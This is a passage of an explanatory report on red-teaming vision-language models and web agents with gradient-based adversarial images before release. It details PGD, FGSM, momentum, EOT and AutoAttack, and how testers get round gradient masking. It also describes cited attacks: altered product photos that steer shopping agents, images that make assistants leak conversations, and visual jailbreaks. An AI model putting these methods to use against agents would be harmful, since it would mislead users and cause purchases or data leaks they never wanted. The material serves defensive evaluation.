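# Testing vision-language models and agents against gradient-based image attacks before release

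## What is tested: a model that sees, and an attacker who changes pixels

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about documents and, increasingly, operate software. To make a VLM operate software, a developer runs it in a loop. The VLM receives a picture of a screen or a scene and names an action, other software carries out the action, and the VLM receives the next picture. A VLM used this way is called a multimodal agent.

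An adversarial image is one that someone has altered to make a model misread it. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Attackers usually find it with a gradient attack, which computes how the model's loss (a measure of how far the output is from the one the attacker wants) changes with each pixel, then changes the pixels to reduce it. To test a model against such attacks before release, the developer computes adversarial images and counts how often they work.

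### A product photo on its way to a click

Take a user who tells an agent to buy the cheapest coffee machine on a results page, and a merchant who sells an expensive one. Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, studied this kind of case. Their merchant can upload any photo of its own product but cannot touch the shop's code or the photos of competitors, and the price stays on the page in plain text. The merchant alters the photo slightly and waits for agents to come by. (Their tests also give the attacker the screenshot that the agent will receive, or equivalent knowledge of the layout, which is more than a merchant would normally have.)

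*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits what happens next into four stages. First, the agent's software builds an observation, which consists of a screenshot and a labeled list of the page's clickable elements. The photo is now a small rectangle in the screenshot, and its listing is, say, element 21. Second, the VLM receives the observation with the user's instruction and answers in free text, for instance that the next action is "Click [21]" because the product matches. Third, a parser keeps the command and discards the reasons. Finally, the software looks up element 21 and sends the click to the browser, the page changes, and the loop starts over.

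A VLM's vision encoder turns the pixels into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what the picture shows. CLIP is the best-known family of such encoders. A projector, usually a small network, converts the embeddings into the form in which the language model receives words, and the language model answers from the converted picture and the instruction together. The encoder is often a small part of the VLM. In the four open models attacked in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026), it held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. But the language model receives information about the picture only through the encoder, so an error there carries through to the projector and the language model.

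The encoder, projector and language model are all differentiable, so an attacker who has the weights can compute how any pixel affects the probability of the answer "Click [21]". The gradient stops at the parser, which is ordinary code. The page also changes more than the model does. Rankings shift and advertisements load, so the listing that was element 21 a minute ago may now be element 14. As Han and colleagues point out, an image computed to produce the answer "21" will then make the agent click whatever is now element 21. A test can therefore record a misreading even when it doesn't lead to a wrong purchase.

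### How small the change is, and why it works

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations (2026)* defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one, that leads a network to a wrong output. Testers need a numerical limit on the change, because an attacker without one could swap the picture for another. The usual limit is the perturbation budget, ε, the most that any pixel value may change.

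An ordinary digital image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker raise or lower each number by at most 8. The common budgets allow the following changes to a red value of 120.

| Budget ε | Largest change | Share of the full range | Red value of 120 may become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 step | 0.4% | 119 to 121 |
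| 4/255 | 4 steps | 1.6% | 116 to 124 |
| 8/255 | 8 steps | 3.1% | 112 to 128 |
| 16/255 | 16 steps | 6.3% | 104 to 136 |

Some papers write the budget as a decimal, which makes large differences easy to miss. The smallest budget that Zini and colleagues report, 0.05, is nearly 13 steps. Their largest, 0.2, is 51 steps, more than six times what Qian and Kang allowed their merchant. An attacker who cares less about being noticed may instead use an adversarial patch, which confines the change to one region but lets the pixels there change much more, or without limit.

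The standard explanation for why a shift of 3% per pixel can change a model's output is that many small changes add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. The same ε therefore has a larger effect when the input has more values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with an average weight size of 0.001, an ε of 8/255 moves the sum by about 4.7. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

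The direction of the changes matters more than their size. Random noise raises the sum at one pixel and lowers it at the next, so the effects largely cancel. In Qian and Kang's control test, the agent picked the expensive item in 7% of scenarios when the product photo had random noise at 8/255, compared with 4% when the photo was clean. A developer therefore learns very little about how a model handles adversarial images by testing it on noisy or grainy ones.

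### From spam filters to VLMs: the history to 2023

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning's success with images. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace them back to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a filter and leave it readable. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, used the gradient to choose the changes and proposed this as a way for designers to assess a classifier's security. Also in 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that deep networks for image recognition gave wrong answers after changes that people could not see. They also found that images computed to mislead one network often misled others, even networks trained on different pictures. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast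 gradient sign method, which computes the changes in a single step and takes little computation. Research on attacks and defences then grew quickly.

Between May and September 2023, several groups applied the method to VLMs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) computed images on openly available encoders, then tested them on other VLMs without using those models' internals. In June, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) used altered images to draw toxic text from models trained to avoid it. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) optimised one image on 66 derogatory sentences and found that it also made models comply with harmful requests of other kinds. In these last two studies, the attacker could be the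 user who sends the image. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023) instead studied attacks on honest users through images made by someone else, and limited pixel changes to 1/255 or 4/255 so that those users would not notice them. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) considered a personal assistant with access to email, and trained images that made a model write the command to send its user's conversation to the attacker. All these studies targeted open models such as OpenFlamingo, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. Their success rates were measured on 2023 models and are weak evidence about a system that a developer would release in 2026.

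### What the attacker wants and knows, and what counts as success

Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user, who wants the model to break its developer's rules, from a malicious third party, who plants data that an honest user's system will process. The merchant with the altered photo is a third party. Third-party attacks are more troubling for agents because the person giving the instructions is also the victim, and because the attacker controls only a small part of the model's input.

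An untargeted attack tries to cause any wrong answer, while a targeted attack tries to cause a particular one, such as a click on the merchant's own listing. In Schlarmann and Hein's formulation, an untargeted attack minimizes the probability of the correct caption, and a targeted attack maximizes the probability of a chosen sentence. Targeted attacks are usually much harder. At a budget of 0.05, Zini and colleagues made the open model Phi-3.5-Vision misdescribe 93% of images but got it to describe a randomly chosen other image only 2% of the time, so either figure alone would be badly misleading about the model's vulnerability.

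Biggio and Roli classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the weights. A grey-box attacker knows some of the components. A black-box attacker sees only the system's answers, though Biggio and Roli add that even this attacker knows that the inputs are pixels and roughly what the system is for. An attacker without the target's weights can still compute an image on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the target, and then try it on the target. Success on the target is called transfer, which according to Zhao and colleagues depends heavily on how similar the two models are.

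Grey-box attacks matter for VLMs because developers reuse vision encoders. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen, for example, shares its encoder with the 3-billion-parameter version. Papers use the labels inconsistently, so it is safer to check what the attacker had access to. Zini and colleagues call their attack white-box although it needs only the encoder's weights, while Qian and Kang write "greybox" for an attacker who has open surrogates and sees only the victim's answers, which most others would call black-box.

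The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. Testers define that goal differently, so two attacks with the same ASR may differ greatly in how much they would harm a user. Schlarmann and Hein counted a success when the output contained the target sentence. Bailey and colleagues required the whole output to match their target string, because a garbled web address is useless to an attacker. Zini and colleagues left the decision to a judge model, a second language model that compared two descriptions. Qian and Kang counted a success when the model selected the expensive item in a single step. Only Han and colleagues looked at the action that the browser executed. Their measure is the closest of these to an end-to-end success rate, the share of cases in which the agent's environment ends in the state the attacker wanted.

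### Optimised pixels and visible text

An attacker can also add text to an image so that the model will act on it. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) studies this as typographic prompt injection. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in camera scenes, where printed words can affect the model's output more than the objects in view do. Visible prompt injection is the broader term for readable instructions planted in a page or picture by any means.

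Attacks that put written instructions in an image work because the model can read them, and they weaken when the text gets hard to read. *Repeat-After-Me (2026)* reports that a sentence injected across the top of the image made Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both closed models, each call the attacker's chosen tool in 47% of cases. The rates fell to 7% and 5%, respectively, when the letters were 8 pixels high, and to zero when the text was almost the colour of the page. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less sensitive to letter size. A person may also spot text that a model can read, or a filter can extract it and search it for instructions.

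Optimised pixel changes contain no words, so there are no instructions for a filter to find or for a model trained to disregard third-party commands to reject. The language model processes the photo as if it showed a bargain. The attacker's search is also easier than with text. Qi and colleagues calculated that in MiniGPT-4, where a picture takes up the space of 32 text tokens, those tokens allow about 10^128 combinations of words, while the picture allows about 10^362507 combinations of pixel values. The pixel values are also close enough together for a gradient to guide the search. The comparable text attack took roughly 12 times as much computation.

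Qian and Kang tested both visible-text attacks and optimised photos on the same 200 shopping scenarios, which gives an estimate of how much an audit misses if it tests only visible text. With white-box access to Mobile-Agent-v2, an agent built on an open VLM, the optimised photo drew the click to the expensive item in 82% of scenarios, compared with 45% for an adversarial pop-up and 32% for a "Best Deal" label. An auditor who used only the two visible attacks would have put the agent's worst case at about half its true level. Against GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024, a photo optimised on one open surrogate model succeeded in only 13% of scenarios, behind the label (19%) and the pop-up (22%). The photo overtook them, at 41%, only when it was optimised on two surrogates together. Neither kind of attack can replace the other in an audit, and which succeeds more often depends on the tester's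 access to the model.

Teams can easily overlook optimised images because the field classifies them separately from injected text. According to the OECD's summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, puts evasion (misleading a model with altered inputs) under predictive AI, and prompt injection and agent security under generative AI. An altered photo that misleads a shopping agent fits both categories, because it uses evasion against a generative AI system. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and expressly excluded classical adversarial attacks on vision models. A team that bases its test plan on the agent-security literature could well include many injected texts but no optimised images.

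### Why the test belongs before release

Biggio and Roli use the history of image spam to warn against waiting for attacks before building defenses. Around 2005, spammers moved their messages into pictures to get past text filters. Defenders responded with software that extracted the text, and spammers then added noise to the pictures to make the extraction fail. Each side reacted to the other's last move, and users received the spam in the meantime. Biggio and Roli recommend that designers instead identify likely threats, simulate the attacks, build countermeasures and repeat the process before the system goes into use.

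With a VLM, the developer is also best placed to run the simulation. Outsiders studying a closed model can only query it or hope that attacks made on other models transfer to it. The developer has the weights and can follow the gradient through the entire model, which Biggio and Roli regard as the way to estimate the worst case. This estimate may overstate what a merchant without the weights could achieve, so an audit also needs transfer tests. That concern largely disappears if the developer publishes the weights, because every attacker then has white-box access and the release cannot be undone. It is also weaker for a closed model that contains an encoder anyone can download.

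Mistakes are more serious when the model is an agent. Bailey and colleagues wrote in 2023 that when software turns a model's text into actions, whoever controls the text controls the actions. Han and colleagues list purchases, bookings and form submissions among the things that web agents now do for their users. A person who gets a wrong caption can check it against the picture, but an agent that misreads a product photo may have placed the order before its user looks at the screen.

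## How gradient attacks work, and what a failed attack proves

A gradient attack searches for the permitted change to an image that most increases a chosen loss. Finding an image that fools the model proves that the model is vulnerable to such changes, but a failed search can mean either that the model is robust or that the search was poor. To tell which, a tester needs to know how the search works.

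### From a linear score to many small steps

The best attack on a linear model can be calculated without a search. It moves every input value by the full budget, ε, in the direction of its weight's sign. This changes the score w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the largest change the budget permits. With a 224 by 224 colour image, a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score changes by about 47.

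If every weight has size 0.01 and the direction of each change is random, the score typically moves by ε × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.12. Changes that all push the score the same way move it 388 times as far. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this effect on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing pixels by up to a quarter of their full range, which leaves such digits readable, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

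A deep network has no single weight for each pixel. The attacker uses the gradient ∇L(x) instead, which has one number for each input value and gives the rate at which the loss L rises as that value rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats these numbers as if they were the weights of a linear model and takes one step of the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here L is the loss on the correct answer, so the attacker wants it to rise. In a targeted attack, L is the loss on the attacker's chosen answer, and the plus becomes a minus.

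On a deep network, the gradient is accurate only close to x. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This is evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of why deep networks are vulnerable, even though the method they derived from it often works. The nonlinearity also means that one big step can overshoot. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that FGSM halved an image classifier's accuracy at the smallest budgets they tried, but raising the budget as far as 32/255 made little further difference.

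The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) instead takes many small steps. Each step changes every pixel value by 1/255, then clips any value that has gone over the budget back to the limit. Under the method's rule for choosing the number of steps, a budget of 8/255 gets ten.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) has the same form. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

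xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns the image to the nearest permitted one. With a limit on each pixel value, the projection is simply clipping, so BIM and PGD take identical steps. The usual difference is the starting point. PGD begins at a random image within the budget, and the software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements BIM as PGD without the random start.

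### Two PGD steps by hand

Take an image of four grey pixels with a budget of 8 and a step size of 5, both on the scale from 0 to 255. Call the changes to the pixels d₁ to d₄, and suppose that they raise the loss by

2d₁ − 3d₂ + 6d₃ − d₃² + d₄

The gradient is then 2 for the first pixel, −3 for the second, 6 − 2d₃ for the third and 1 for the fourth. This example starts the attack at the original image to keep the arithmetic short.

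| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 64 | 200 | 252 | 0 |
| Gradient | +2 | −3 | +6 | +1 | |
| After a step of 5 | 125 | 59 | 205 | 257 | |
| After projection | 125 | 59 | 205 | 255 | 33 |
| New gradient | +2 | −3 | −4 | +1 | |
| After a step of 5 | 130 | 54 | 200 | 260 | |
| After projection | 128 | 56 | 200 | 255 | 43 |

Only the sign of each gradient matters, so pixel 3 moves no further than pixel 4 on the first step even though its gradient is six times as large. The projection keeps pixels 1 and 2 within 8 of their original values and holds pixel 4 at 255, the brightest possible value.

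Pixel 3 shows why the attack recomputes the gradient. Its best value is 203. The first step overshoots it, so the gradient changes sign and the second step moves the pixel back. A single FGSM step of 8 would have left pixel 3 at 208 and raised the loss by only 27.

The fixed step size also keeps the attack from reaching the true maximum, a rise in loss of 52. If the attack continues, pixel 3 alternates between 205 and 200 forever, and the rise in loss alternates between 48 and 43. Halving the step and continuing from the better of the two images brings the rise to 51.75. A tester who never tried a smaller step would have underestimated what an attacker can do and seen no sign of the error in the output.

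### Restarts, momentum and AutoAttack

The loss of a real network has many local peaks, so where the attack starts may affect where it ends. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different images, but their final losses were nearly the same. The researchers conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

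Other results suggest that restarts are still worth the computation. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), a PGD attack with 100 steps lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator who used 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts lowered it to 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 images. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that three random starts per image also raised attack success rates on CLIP encoders.

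Momentum smooths the path. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running total of past gradients and step in the direction of its sign:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁

The factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept, and dividing by the gradient's size stops any single step from dominating. The images were computed on one classifier, Inception v3, and tested on that classifier and a related one, Inception v4.

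| Attack computed on Inception v3 | Success on Inception v3 | Success on Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 72.3% | 28.2% |
| Many steps (BIM) | 100% | 22.8% |
| Many steps with momentum | 100% | 48.8% |

An iterative attack without momentum fits the image so closely to the network used to create it that it succeeds less often on a second network than the simpler one-step attack does. Adding momentum more than doubles the iterative attack's success rate on the second network. A white-box test would not reveal this difference, because both iterative attacks succeed every time on the first network. Momentum is therefore mostly useful to attackers who lack the target's weights, and they often combine it with gradients from several surrogate models.

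Badly chosen settings for any of these attacks make a model look safer than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces Auto-PGD, which leaves the tester to choose only the number of steps. It starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.

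AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with different losses and two other attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong class. Square Attack makes random changes, keeps those that help, and uses no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks makes the model misclassify it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models whose creators had published figures for robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under attack. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for all but one model. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

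AutoAttack cannot run unchanged on a VLM that writes free text, because its losses compare scores across a fixed set of classes. A tester could adapt it to a model that picks from a short list, such as the numbered elements on a web page. If the model's output is more open-ended, the tester has to choose what the loss measures.

### What the attacker optimises on a VLM

The most direct objective is to make a chosen text likely. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The attacker therefore minimises

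L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | image, instruction, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the chosen text. Success shows that the attacker can control the output, which is what someone who wants a particular click needs. It is a demanding test. If "Click [21]" takes five tokens and the altered image gives each a probability of 90%, a model that samples its output will produce the full command only 59% of the time. The attack also needs gradients through the whole VLM, and an image computed with one user instruction may fail with another.

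An attacker who only wants to cause errors can lower the likelihood of the right answer instead. Success shows that the model is unreliable, but not that an attacker can choose its output. When the model answers in free text, a correct description can be worded in many ways, and an attack that makes one wording unlikely may just lead the model to use another. The tester therefore needs to check whether the meaning changed.

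An untargeted attack can disturb more than the likelihood of the expected answer. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) compared seven untargeted attacks on three open VLMs, with 1,000 gradient steps for each of 100 images. One attack lowered that likelihood, one made the model's output as uncertain as possible, and four disrupted the features inside the network. The paper's own attack also disrupted the features, and pushed them in directions that the network's next layer shrinks.

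The paper's own attack objective did the most damage on all three models, measured by how similar in meaning the descriptions were before and after the attack. Its lead over the next-best objective was 8% to 20% on Qwen2.5-VL but less than 1% on Gemma 3. A tester who used only one objective could therefore underestimate the damage to one model much more than to another, which would distort a comparison between them. The budgets ran from 0.002 to 0.005, or about 0.5 to 1.3 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. An ordinary image file can't store half a step, so results at the smallest budget show how sensitive the models are but don't correspond to a photo someone could upload.

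The third kind of objective leaves out the language model. Zini and colleagues compute the embedding of the altered image and minimise its mean squared distance from the embedding of a target image. For an untargeted attack, they add a little random noise to the image and then maximise the distance from the original embedding. Without the noise, the distance and its gradient would both start at zero, so the attack would have no direction to move in.

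An attack on a CLIP encoder can also use text as its target, because CLIP embeds pictures and sentences in the same space. *XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) pushes a picture's embedding away from sentences that describe its true content and pulls it toward sentences about something else.

Attacks on the encoder take little compute and do not depend on the user's instruction, which a merchant cannot know in advance. But they test only part of the system, because the language model may still answer correctly from a displaced embedding or give a wrong answer that doesn't help the attacker. At a budget of 0.05, the targeted attack by Zini and colleagues succeeded on 41% of images with Granite-Vision, 26% with FastVLM and 9% with Qwen2.5-VL. These rates do not measure how often an attacker could make the same model output "Click [21]".

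### Patches, universal images and random transformations

A patch attack uses the same update, but the attacker multiplies the change by a mask that is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 elsewhere, so pixels outside the region never change. In the linear model, if mid-grey pixel values can move by half the full range, a patch of 56 by 56 pixels can shift the score by about 47, as much as a change of 8/255 across the whole 224 by 224 picture. The patch covers about 6% of the area, but it would be plainly visible.

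Some masks are much smaller. Hu and colleagues changed only two thin crossing lines, about 1% of the pixels, and the accuracy of one CLIP encoder still fell from 93% to 41%. On a shopping page, the product photo is a masked region, because the merchant controls only that rectangle of the screenshot. If the merchant also wants the photo to look normal, both the mask and a small pixel budget apply. A test that lets the attacker change the whole screenshot therefore overstates what a merchant can do.

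The attacks described so far compute a new change for each image. A universal attack searches for a single change that works on many, by raising the average loss over a collection of images or instructions. The jailbreak image of Qi and colleagues was universal in this sense, because it worked for harmful requests that were not used to make it. *One Noise to Rule Them All* (2024) applies one noise pattern to many views of the same object. Universal images are harder to find, but they can be reused without further optimisation. A fair test has to use images or instructions that the attacker did not optimise on.

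Averaging can also help an image survive handling. A photo may be shrunk, shifted or rotated before it reaches the model, and any of these can spoil a change tuned to exact pixel values. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, therefore proposed expectation over transformation (EOT), which maximises the average log-probability of the target over random transformations t:

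average over t of log p(target | t(x′))

To make an altered image keep working when it is rotated, rescaled or otherwise changed, the attacker computes the gradient through a few random transformations at each step and averages the results. "Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested this method on 1,000 photos, each with a randomly chosen target class. Each altered photo was tested under 1,000 new random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness and noise, and on average the classifier chose the target class 96.4% of the time. The paper also tested 3D-printed objects with altered surfaces, photographed from various angles. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photos, and a baseball as an espresso in 59%.

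A wider range of transformations requires a larger change to the image, and the attacker has to guess the range. If an agent's software resizes screenshots in a way that the tester left out of the average, the attack may fail because of that omission, which a better-informed attacker would easily fix.

For VLMs, averaging gradients over several crops of an image also reduces noise. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that two heavily overlapping crops of the same image can give nearly perpendicular gradients in the vision transformers that most VLMs use as encoders. An attack that relies on the gradient from a single crop may therefore waste many of its steps.

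### What success proves and failure leaves open

Suppose a tester runs PGD for 100 steps against an agent, and one altered photo makes the agent click the wrong thing. The photo proves that the agent has a weakness under the test conditions. Anyone with the same model can check this by running the photo again, however simple the search that found it. Someone may object that a real attacker would lack the model's weights or the page layout, but this only questions whether the test conditions are realistic.

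If no photo works, PGD has still returned only the highest loss it found, which may be well below the highest loss possible within the budget. Robust accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker has to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

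The bound is much looser for some models than for others. Mądry and colleagues protected a classifier of small photos by adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial images generated as it learns. AutoAttack later lowered the classifier's measured robust accuracy from 47.0% to 44.0%, so the original PGD test had come close. In the same comparison, AutoAttack lowered another model's published figure from 66.9% to 26.9%. The second model looked much more robust than the first in the published figures but was far weaker against AutoAttack.

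A report of a failed attack means little unless it describes the attack. Others can check and improve on a specific claim, such as that the model resisted 100 steps of PGD, with five restarts, aimed at one chosen command under a perturbation limit of 8/255. Such a test can't support the much broader claim that the model is robust to adversarial images.

### Certificates, and why they stop short of agents

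A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a given size will alter the model's answer on a particular input. Certificates give a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the two bounds nearly meet for one classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier came with a proof that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its measured accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure must lie between them. The model's creators had reported 96.38% from their own attacks, which was too high.

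For large networks, the most practical route to a certificate is randomised smoothing. The operator makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability p, and p is above one half, then the winning label cannot change for any alteration of total length less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

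where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The operator can only estimate p from samples, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence.

The certified region can be small. If σ is 0.25 and all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the operator can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 0.62. But a change of 8/255 to every value of a 224 by 224 colour picture has a length of about 12.2, roughly 20 times the radius. If the change is spread evenly over the picture, the certificate covers less than half a step of 1/255 per pixel value. More noise would enlarge the radius, but noise of 0.25 already shifts a typical pixel value by dozens of steps, which would probably make the small print in a screenshot unreadable.

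Free text raises a more basic difficulty, because it has no labels to count. A thousand noisy copies of a photo may yield a thousand different sentences, many with the same meaning. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a separate classifier, called an oracle, to compare the outputs. Their theory links the number of samples to a certified radius, provided the oracle's error rate has a known bound. They also show that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples can suffice with little loss, which matters because every sample requires a full run of a VLM.

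This makes certificates possible for VLMs, but the guarantee is only as good as the bound on the oracle's errors. If the oracle is a language model that decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, bounding its errors is itself a research problem. The comparison is easier when an agent chooses from a short list of actions, since "Click [21]" either matches another command or doesn't.

Even then, the certificate covers a single decision. An agent's next screenshot depends on its last action and on whatever the page has loaded since, so the operator would need a new certificate at every step and would have to run the agent in its smoothed form throughout. The certificate also shows only that the decision is stable, so an agent that picks the wrong product on the clean page can still have a valid certificate for that choice. A developer in 2026 could reasonably use certificates for narrow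 components, but the evidence about a whole agent will have to come mainly from attacks.

### Gradient masking

An attack can fail even when the model is vulnerable, and testers who rely on attacks for evidence need to recognize when this happens. The best-studied case is gradient masking, where missing or misleading gradients keep the attack from finding adversarial images that another method would find.

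Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described three causes and a way around each:

- Some systems contain an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding or certain kinds of image cleaning. The attacker runs the system normally, but computes the gradient as if the operation had left the image unchanged or as if a smooth approximation had taken its place. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, and usually good enough over many steps.
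- Others change the input at random, so that a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. The attacker averages over many runs, as in EOT.
- In very long chains of computation the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, for which the gradient behaves.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that all claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's new attacks broke six of these completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and broke the seventh in part. The two defences that did not mask gradients were forms of adversarial training. All nine teams had tested their own defences, so the result is stronger evidence that such tests easily go wrong than that the teams were careless.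 It is the main reason researchers now expect defences to be tested with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the particular defence.

The same three researchers list five warning signs.

| Observation | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | Many steps should find at least as much as one |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker knows everything that the black-box attacker knows, and more |
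| An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images | Without a limit, the attacker could replace the picture |
| Random sampling finds adversarial images where the gradient attack finds none | Following a working gradient should beat guessing |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | Every change allowed under the small budget is still allowed |

Croce and Hein found a clear example of the second sign. On one defended classifier, their better gradient attack cut accuracy to 32.3%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, cut it to 20.4%. The defence's creators had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%.

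Masking can also come from the loss function. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right class. When that probability is almost exactly 1, the gradient is almost exactly zero, and the computer may round it to zero. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing its answers. Croce and Hein therefore divide the gap between the right class's score and the highest wrong score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that any constant cancels out. On one model, Auto-PGD left 89.5% of images correctly classified when it used cross-entropy and none when it used a targeted form of the new loss.

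A VLM computes its token probabilities in the same way, so an attack that lowers the likelihood of the right answer may stall on a very confident model. Aiming at a wrong answer avoids this problem, because a wrong answer with a tiny probability has a large loss and a usable gradient. A tester who only wants to know whether the model can err may therefore do better by aiming at several wrong answers in turn and counting any error. In 35 of 36 comparisons on photo classifiers, Croce and Hein's new loss was more effective when they aimed it at particular wrong classes.

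Gradient masking can occur even in a model with no added defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found it in ordinary networks trained on images from voting. The networks were so confident in their predictions that their gradients were rounded to zero, and on one network the attack's success did not rise steadily with the budget. A modified loss function overcame the problem. Developers should therefore check a VLM for signs of masking even if they have added no defences.

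The tests of Phi-3.5-Vision by Zini and colleagues may be an example. Their targeted attack succeeded on 2% of images at a budget of 0.05, and on 1.6% at both 0.10 and 0.20. They conclude that the model is highly robust to such attacks, but the attack's failure to improve with four times the budget is the fifth warning sign. The untargeted attack on the same encoder usually succeeded, so the gradients are clearly of some use. The encoder may really resist steering, or 50 steps toward a single target embedding may be a poor search for this model. More steps, several restarts and a run with no limit on the perturbation would help to decide. Without a limit, an attacker can simply substitute the target picture, so if the attack still failed, the fault would lie in the attack.

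## White-box experiments on single models

White-box experiments should show the most an attacker could achieve, but their results vary widely, even within one family of models. Published white-box success rates for Qwen2.5-VL range from 6.5% to 94% at similar pixel budgets. The rates differ partly because some attacks are better at finding a perturbation that works, and partly because researchers define success differently.

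### Two models in a simulated shop

Paredes La Torre (2026), in *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, built a small web shop and used two open VLMs, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as shopping agents in it. The agent received a screenshot of the shop and a command such as "buy a sweater", and returned an action that browser-automation software carried out. One product photo contained an adversarial perturbation with a budget of 16/255.

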